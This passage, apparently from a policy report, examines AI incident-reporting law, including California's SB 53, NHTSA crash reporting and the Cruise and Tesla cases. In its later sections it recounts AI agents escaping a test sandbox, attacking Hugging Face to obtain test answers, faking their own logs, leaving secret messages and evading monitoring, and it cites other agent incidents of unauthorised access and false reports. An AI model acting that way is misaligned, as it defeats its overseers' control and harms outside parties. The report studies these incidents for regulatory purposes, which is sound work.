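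According to MedTech Dive, BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, said that after an FDA inspection in March 2020 it had reviewed 2 million past service records and reported the events it found. If that is right, many of its reports were late because the company had started looking properly. A regulator that used these figures alone to decide which firms to penalise would discourage this kind of search, which is the problem Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting is meant to solve.

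All these figures leave out events that the company never heard about. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Many of the reactions that do reach the FDA take a long time to be recognised. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from a patient's reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report. Before the FDA issued a warning, the median delay for three drugs with newly discovered side effects ranged from 173 to 328 days; afterwards, it ranged from 16 to 87 days. Doctors presumably recognised the reactions sooner once they knew what to look for.

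A 15-day deadline covers only a small part of a 328-day delay. The same may be true of AI incidents, since SB 53's deadline starts only at discovery. If a developer takes five months to notice that a model has been evading its monitoring, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would shorten the total delay by less than a tenth.

### Could an authority learn from someone else?

OSHA can look for missing reports in compensation claims and hospital records, but California has no equivalent records for AI incidents. Comparing the reports that a developer sends to California, New York and the EU would not substitute for such records, because those reports all depend on the same company noticing the event and choosing to disclose it.

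Press coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two records of accidents involving self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025: the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from news stories, and the collision reports that companies testing such cars must file with California within ten days. The database held at most four incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.199.

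The two sources cover somewhat different events, because journalists don't write about scratched bumpers and the database is not limited to California. The reason to have a reporting duty with a low trigger is that it captures events journalists would not cover. SB 53's trigger is so high that the press would probably report most of the events it covers anyway.

California also collects the number of miles each company drives autonomously, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. SB 53 does not require AI developers to report a comparable measure of use. If the state's annual totals rise from two incidents to six, the totals alone won't show whether AI has become more dangerous or people are using it three times as much.

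Customers and business partners are a more promising source of reports. Only about 30,000 of the 640,000 drug reports in 2013 went directly to the FDA, and the drug study recommended encouraging patients and doctors to bypass the manufacturer. Michaels describes a factory where a worker lost a finger. OSHA learned of the injury from a staffing agency, which either had a duty to report it or chose to. When inspectors arrived, managers had closed off a whole production line, parked forklifts in front of the doors and turned out the lights. California accepts reports from the public, but SB 53 does not require a hospital or bank that uses a model to send one.

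### What agencies did with the reports

OSHA responded formally to most of the reports it received. From January 2015 to April 2017, employers reported 27,467 deaths and severe injuries. In response, the agency inspected 10,475 workplaces and had employers carry out 14,834 investigations themselves. Together, the inspections and investigations equal 92% of the number of reports.

Many of these responses were weak. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General estimated that in 87% of employer investigations, OSHA either recorded no justification for leaving the matter to the employer or closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard was gone. OSHA also did not check whether employers' information was accurate. Michigan inspectors followed up on reports from employers and hospitals by visiting 327 workplaces where someone had lost a finger or limb, and found that 179 employers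 (55%) had not yet fixed the cause.

Prompt reports let inspectors talk to witnesses while their memories were fresh and see the site before anyone had changed it. In Michigan, inspections that followed an employer's report typically took place within a month, while those based on hospital records could come up to six months after the hospital visit. The reports also revealed patterns that no single employer could have seen. OSHA's Atlanta office noticed that many supermarket and restaurant workers were losing fingertips to food slicers, and sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. An AI office that received reports from several developers could similarly notice, for example, that the same attack worked on all their models.

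Reports that arrive on time can also achieve nothing. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, examined how NHTSA used carmakers' early-warning data. The agency did little to verify that the data were complete, which helps explain why Honda's missing claims went unnoticed for so long. It also overlooked important information it already had. By 2007 NHTSA held a state trooper's report linking GM's ignition switch to air bags that had not inflated in a fatal crash, but GM did not issue a recall until 2014. GM deserved its penalty for reporting late, but an earlier report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it.

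Some evidence suggests that reporting duties reduce harm overall. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in complaints about breaches. These results suggest that how a law defines a reportable breach can matter as much as whether it requires reporting.

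### Punishing silence or protecting those who speak

Aviation has the best-known alternative to reporting under threat of a penalty. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The airlines' regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, cannot use the reports for enforcement except in certain cases. Since 1975, the system has received more than 2 million reports and revealed hazards that the regulator had not learned about in any other way.

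Most of the incidents that a safety reporting system collects would not fall under a law like SB 53. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If a law requires reports only after an injury, regulators miss most of the chances to learn how injuries happen.

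Copying the aviation system has proved difficult. American railways set up a close copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

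Confidential reporting also might not be able to replace a mandatory duty because an AI company would gain much less from a promise of immunity if there were no penalties. A pilot who reports a mistake gets some protection from punishment, which is worth having only because the regulator punishes pilots for mistakes it learns about in other ways.

Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely works both for learning safety lessons and for holding companies to account. Fear of a fine makes people less willing to volunteer information, while anonymity makes it hard for a regulator to follow up. They propose separate systems. Regulators usually receive the mandatory reports of serious harm, and agencies without enforcement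 powers often handle the voluntary ones.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) similarly recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, since each leaves gaps. Healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports, for instance, led to unreported incidents and data that nobody could compare. The paper also proposes an independent board to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, much as transport boards investigate crashes.

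The case for running a confidential reporting system alongside a legal duty to report seems strong. The company most likely to hide a serious incident is the least likely to volunteer it, so a confidential system cannot replace a duty with penalties. But if the duty covers only serious harm, the authority learns very little about near misses. Legislators could extend the duty to near misses, but Wei and Heim report wide agreement that companies should not be punished for what they disclose about them. SB 53 is already consistent with that principle because it penalises only the failure to report, though a report can still lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

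### What a short AI report leaves out

SB 53 requires little more in a report than a date, a reason and a short description. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, show how little that would reveal. They use the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and list what an official would need to know to judge how serious it was:

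- how hard the test environment was to escape from;
- what instructions and incentives the models had;
- how their safeguards differed from those of the models the public uses;
- how the company detected the break-in, and how long that took;
- whether anything similar had happened before;
- what would change before testing resumed.

A developer could leave out all of this and still file a complete report on time. An authority might therefore win every late-reporting case it brought and still not know whether the public was at risk. But the short form takes little effort to complete, so a developer has no excuse for delay. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light duty could reasonably cover many more events, including thefts of models and losses of control that have hurt nobody.

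They are also right that the present trigger puts investigation and reporting in the wrong order. Someone has to investigate an incident to decide whether it showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but the report is supposed to help the authority decide whether an investigation is needed. A developer that has not investigated may sincerely believe it has nothing to report.

### A brief notice, then a full report

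Arnold and Llerena propose that the law require only a simple notice at first when rapid reporting would get in the way of containing an incident. A thorough report would follow once the incident was over, or when officials asked for it. Wei and Heim suggest something similar for severe incidents, and point out that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act already allows an incomplete first report.

In China, if a medicine may have caused a death, the company must notify the drug regulator within 24 hours and send a complete report within 15 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. Most other major regulators require only the 15-day report. The Chinese rule gives the regulator an earlier warning, at the risk that the warning turns out to be wrong.

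Among AI rules, the EU's code of practice is closest to this design, with its regular updates and final report. SB 53 requires only the first report, which may be the least informative because the developer knows least about an incident in the first days.

A second report would add some work for developers, though probably not much. If a developer had ten reportable events a year and spent 200 hours of staff time on each full report, the total would be 2,000 hours, or about one full-time employee. Any developer large enough to face penalties has at least $500 million in revenue. The more serious worries are that engineers would have to stop fixing the problem to answer questions, and that trade secrets would leak. Delaying the full report until the incident is over addresses the first worry. For the second, Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules.

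Another proposal is to let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. This would encourage candour but make deadlines almost impossible to enforce, because an authority can't show that a developer was late if it doesn't know who sent the report. Anonymous reporting would suit near misses better than serious incidents.

Authorities would also have to pay for people who can read the full reports and know enough to ask good questions. Arnold and Llerena accept that this means hiring staff and probably paying outside auditors. OSHA's experience suggests that governments may neglect this work. The Department of Labor OIG still lists as open its recommendation that OSHA write guidance and train staff to detect missing reports.

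Europe may move the other way on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 to 96 hours, and requiring a report to the authority only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk. Authorities would receive fewer reports and could give each one more attention, but they would not hear about smaller breaches that might have warned them of a larger one. Arnold and Llerena want AI law to do the opposite and require more reports, with less information in each at first.

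Under a two-stage duty, the first notice would be easy to enforce if its trigger were wide and simple, because an authority would need to prove only that something had happened and that no notice came. The second report would be harder to police. If its deadline ran from the end of an incident, developers could dispute when the incident ended. They could also send a long document on time that avoided the important questions. To prove that such a report was incomplete, the authority would have to find out for itself what had happened. Arnold and Llerena therefore want authorities to have investigative powers as well. With those powers, an authority might discover enough to bring a harm-based case instead.

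## Automated vehicles: the first AI reporting deadlines to be enforced

Since 2021, companies that make or operate automated vehicles have had to report crashes to NHTSA within days, a duty with a wide, simple trigger. The first penalties over AI incident reports followed a crash covered by this duty, although the company had sent its reports to NHTSA on time.

### The standing order

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under its general power to demand reports. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing businesses, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed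 while a human driver must stay attentive.

NHTSA has since relaxed the deadlines, which run from the day the company receives notice of a crash.

| Result of the crash | 2021 order | 2023 amendment | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days (the road user must have been struck) |
| Only an air bag deployment or a towed vehicle | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days (towing counts only for automated driving) |
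| Other crashes, automated driving only | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with most minor damage caused by others left out |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025, is still in force in December 2026, and runs until April 2028. Some observers had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

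A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the maximum rate, the penalty would reach the cap in almost 14 years for one missing report and in 50 days for 100. SB 53's penalty doesn't grow with the delay in this way.

The trigger is also much easier to prove than SB 53's. A company must report if its system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not the system caused it. "Notice" includes unverified information from any source, such as a news story or a customer's claim, so the company can't delay its report until its own inquiry is finished. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives.

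NHTSA's 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency gave up the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, but NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a serious crash. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, though part of the drop comes from better estimates. The regulator with the most experience of AI incident reports found that a one-day deadline added little to its investigations. New York and Illinois will require reports within three days, but that deadline may be no more useful unless staff are ready to read the reports.

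### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman on a San Francisco crossing, throwing her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by GM. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

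More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The firm worked for Cruise and GM, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no government officials. It found that Cruise's staff had meant to play the full video and let officials see for themselves what happened. Poor internet connections probably kept officials at three meetings from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging.

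Cruise's written reports also left out what the car had done after it first stopped, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed its one-day report to NHTSA on 3 October and a required update on 11 October, then corrected the omission on 3 November. NHTSA had discovered the omission by watching the video, which Cruise had sent at NHTSA's request on 3 October, before filing the first report.

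Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm also criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude to officials and its basic misunderstanding of what regulators required. Luu, a software engineer who summarised the report, argues that the conduct it condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If that is right, AI developers may make similar mistakes when they first have to report an incident.

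Four authorities took action over the crash.

| Date | Authority | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Driverless permits suspended |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | No full account of the crash for 15 days | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of supervision |
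| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | A false record in a federal investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement |

The California Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. According to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), a Cruise employee telephoned one of the commission's analysts on 3 October but said only that the car had stopped on impact. The commission received the full video on 19 October. Cruise's employees say the commission had declined an earlier offer to see it.

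Cruise first offered to settle for $75,000. A judge asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and the company raised its offer to that total, $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) described this as the maximum penalty allowed. The commission's ruling had also cited a general provision that allows up to $100,000 per offence, which might have produced a penalty of $1.5 million over 15 days. However, that provision is written for public utilities and may not have applied to Cruise.

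NHTSA's penalty may have been close to the legal maximum for this crash. The first report stayed uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. If each day counted as a separate violation for each report, there would be 54 violations, with a maximum penalty of $1.24 million at the 2021 rate or $1.51 million at the 2025 rate. But NHTSA didn't publish a calculation, and its consent order also released Cruise from penalties over all its earlier crash reports, including four it had amended.

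The order had no deferred penalty. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting, meet with NHTSA every 90 days, and provide regular figures on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. These requirements let NHTSA use a reporting violation to obtain much broader information about the company's safety.

### Late, incomplete or false

Lateness played only a small part in these cases. Cruise met both of NHTSA's deadlines, so a regulator that checked only the dates would have found nothing wrong. The CPUC came closest to punishing delay, because it treated the missing information as a failure that continued each day until Cruise supplied it.

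An authority can show that a report is incomplete only if it knows what the company left out and can show that the form required it. NHTSA had the video, and its form explicitly required companies to describe what happened after the crash. SB 53 has no such requirement. If a developer reported that an agent had injured a patient but left out that the agent then altered its own logs, California might struggle to show that the report broke the rule.

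A criminal charge of falsifying a record also requires proof of intent. Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record intended to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise paid the fine, cooperated and ran a safety compliance programme.

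This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging through the video. Cruise also sent NHTSA the video on the day of the report, which seems inconsistent with trying to hide the dragging. But a company can expect an official to rely on its written account, and Cruise repeated the omission eight days later. As in the Spectrum Brands case, information the regulator already had did not excuse a bad report.

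Cruise also made the prosecutors' work easier by giving them some legally privileged documents and making witnesses available. A developer that refused to do the same would be harder to convict.

The three payments came to $2,112,500. Cruise paid the injured woman almost four times as much, $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Failures of reporting or candour account for all the public penalties, but only 21% of the total once the settlement is included. The injury prompted all of these actions, as injuries prompted most of the penalties over conventional defects.

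### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla is a better test of whether the agency will punish lateness alone. It opened the inquiry on 19 August 2025, according to its *Opening Resume* (2025). Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla filed some in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. The company blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA (2025).

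In September NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which identified 123 potentially late reports. NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash, which employee learned of it first, and whether any system failures had delayed that notice. The agency also said it had information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might never have reported to NHTSA. Tesla's answers were due by 6 November 2025.

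The case may depend on where the data were during those months. The deadline runs from notice, and notice includes information from any internal source. If the cars had sent crash data to Tesla's servers and nobody looked at them, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice from the day the data arrived. If faulty communication modules in the cars had never sent the data, Tesla could say that it had no notice until it learned of the crashes some other way. NHTSA asked about both possibilities. The same dispute could arise under SB 53's "discovering" standard.

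If each of the 123 reports were a separate violation and each were 41 days late, Tesla's total penalty would reach the cap of about $139 million, 66 times what Cruise paid in all three cases. The 2025 amendment wouldn't help Tesla, because NHTSA kept the right to punish breaches of the earlier versions. A settlement would probably be far smaller, particularly if Tesla found the missing crashes itself.

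NHTSA sent another information request under the same number on 10 October 2025. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a penalty or closed the inquiry. More than a year after the inquiry opened, it is still unclear whether the agency will penalise a large company purely for reporting AI crashes late.

### Permits and witnesses

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. Fortune (2024) reported that GM laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees and replaced nearly all of its management. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though growing competition and the cost of expanding the business also contributed.

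The DMV also acted much faster than the authorities that imposed penalties. It suspended the permits 22 days after the crash, while NHTSA's consent order took almost a year. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension and required Cruise to show that it had met the conditions for getting the permits back. The suspension automatically stopped Cruise's driverless passenger service, and the CPUC kept the permit for that service suspended after Cruise agreed to pay its penalty.

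These consequences were not all due to Cruise's poor candour. The DMV also found that Cruise's cars were unsafe, and a complete report on 3 October would have revealed the same dangerous manoeuvre, so Cruise might have lost its permits sooner. The DMV accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging at their first meeting, but Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish which video Cruise had shown there.

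The power to suspend a permit can therefore discourage honest reporting as well as encourage it, unless the authority treats companies that disclose a problem more leniently than those that hide it.

California, New York and Illinois don't require a permit to release a frontier model, so they can't suspend one after a bad report. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is also less than what Cruise paid NHTSA. The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and fine the provider if it refuses. But the provider doesn't need a permit there either, so the Commission has to make the case for taking the model off the market.

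Crashes are also much easier to detect than most AI incidents. Cruise could not have hidden the collision itself, which happened on a city street and was in the news within hours. NHTSA knew which video to ask for because it knew there had been a crash. Even then, the agency learned about the dragging from the company's own recording. If a model evades its monitoring inside an AI laboratory, there may be no police report, injured bystander or news story from which officials could learn that a recording exists. The chance of detection, which the economic models depend on, could then be close to zero.

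## Frontier AI developers: the first cases in California and Europe

Officials may find no evidence when a model misbehaves inside a laboratory, but sometimes the model attacks an outsider, who notices. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible.

The agents were in an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the test answers. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer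 datasets.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing. No reporting deadline prompted either company's announcement, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state anything.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four categories. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the break-in clearly did not fit three of them and might not fit the fourth.

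| Category | The break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
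| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Disputed | Doubtful |

The agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked another company without human direction. The second and third categories describe this conduct, but they also require harm, which was missing here.

The fourth category has three elements. The first is that the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about this because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means of completing the task.

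Evidence published in late August suggests deception. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state would still have to show that the faked logs were meant to defeat OpenAI's monitoring.

The second element excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED and Mission Local describe the exclusion more broadly, as if SB 53 did not cover incidents during safety evaluations at all. That reading would exempt most of what goes wrong in a developer's tests, but the statute's wording supports the narrower one.

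Arnold and Llerena considered the third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most other improvements, and this incident came nowhere near causing mass casualties. One could reply that the clause concerns risk, not damage, and that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody ordered is strong evidence of risk. No court has considered either argument.

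State officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

Snow's answer came more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, so Snow may not have taken the faked logs into account. The answer also does not bind a court or the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. But it would be awkward for California to penalise a company for not reporting an event when the office that receives the reports had said it was not reportable.

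Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened, or that companies have not reported incidents they should have.

### When would the deadline have started?

If a court decided that the break-in was reportable, the 15 days would run from the date OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If that happened on 16 July, the report would have been due on 31 July.

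The state could argue for a much earlier date. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If "discovering" includes what a careful developer would have noticed, and the signs were clear enough by 20 June, a report on that first escape was due on 5 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything. If the word requires actual knowledge, OpenAI would not yet have had to report an escape it had missed through poor monitoring.

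The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, would require earlier reporting. Notice from Hugging Face on 16 July would probably support a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lost control, so a report would be due on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's public statement. But both states use California's four categories, so the same doubts about what triggers a report would apply.

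### California v. OpenAI

With no clear reporting violation to pursue, the authorities turned to other laws. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September.

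Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared its corporate restructuring, under a binding agreement that required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the same article, he was also monitoring the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws, all of which existed before SB 53.

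On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53.

The state makes three main accusations in the complaint's introduction:

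- OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".
- It misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

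None of these is an accusation of late reporting. The first makes this a harm-based case, since the state has to show public danger. The second is about deception. The third is procedural, but it concerns subpoenas that Bonta's office issued after the incident became public.

The state could still bring an SB 53 violation into the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so plaintiffs can base a claim on the breach of another statute, and the state could try to cite a failure to report an incident as an unlawful practice. It could also add a separate SB 53 claim if OpenAI's internal records showed that an incident had met the law's reporting trigger.

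According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide details of the rest, and without them it cannot tell whether any fitted SB 53's deception category. California may therefore be unable to bring a late-reporting case until a dispute over a subpoena ends.

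OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

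The independent report is a limited answer because its scope was narrow. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded. The report therefore contains little information about what OpenAI knew and when, which is central to the state's case and would be central to any dispute over a reporting deadline.

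OpenAI may also point to Snow's testimony. In August one state office said the break-in was below the reporting threshold, and in November another described OpenAI's testing as a continuing threat to "any computer or network connected to the internet". The two positions are compatible, because a public nuisance does not have to threaten 50 lives. A judge may still ask why the state did not require a report about something it considers so dangerous.

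### What the suit could cost

The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, or up to $5,000 per violation combined. As in *Mirama*, the case about exploding juicers, the total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each acknowledged loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
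| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each customer misled (hypothetical number) | 100,000 | $500 million |

If the court counted incidents, the penalty for the attack on Hugging Face would be very small, and the penalty for a single SB 53 violation could be 200 times as large. Counting customers instead would make the penalty far larger than SB 53 allows for one missing report. Prosecutors therefore have a financial reason to emphasise misleading statements, which can reach many people at once.

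The state also wants OpenAI to pay restitution and give up any profits from the alleged violations. More important, it wants a court order that would change how the company tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other private organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that another agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53 penalties, so private plaintiffs who want to stop a developer's conduct have to use other laws, whether or not the developer reported on time.

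### Complaints about published safety frameworks

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that rule in February 2026 and again in September.

The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

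OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

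To win a case like this, California would have to prove both what an ambiguous sentence meant and what the model could do, which would be about as hard as proving harm.

The September complaint looks much easier. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

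OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fitted regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

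An official could check this complaint by reading OpenAI's framework and the reports released with the three models. The main defence would be that the framework did not promise to publish the tiers, or that another assessment was sufficient. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as a violation and $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

California has announced no SB 53 penalty over either complaint. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta's later suit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what the Midas Project alleged. But the suit cites that failure as a reason the company's public promises were misleading.

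The September complaint shows that an easy procedural case doesn't have to involve an incident report. Anyone who reads a developer's publications can notice that a risk assessment is missing, whereas noticing a missing incident report requires knowing that an incident occurred. If California wants a simple first case under SB 53, it may well choose one about a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

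### The European inquiries

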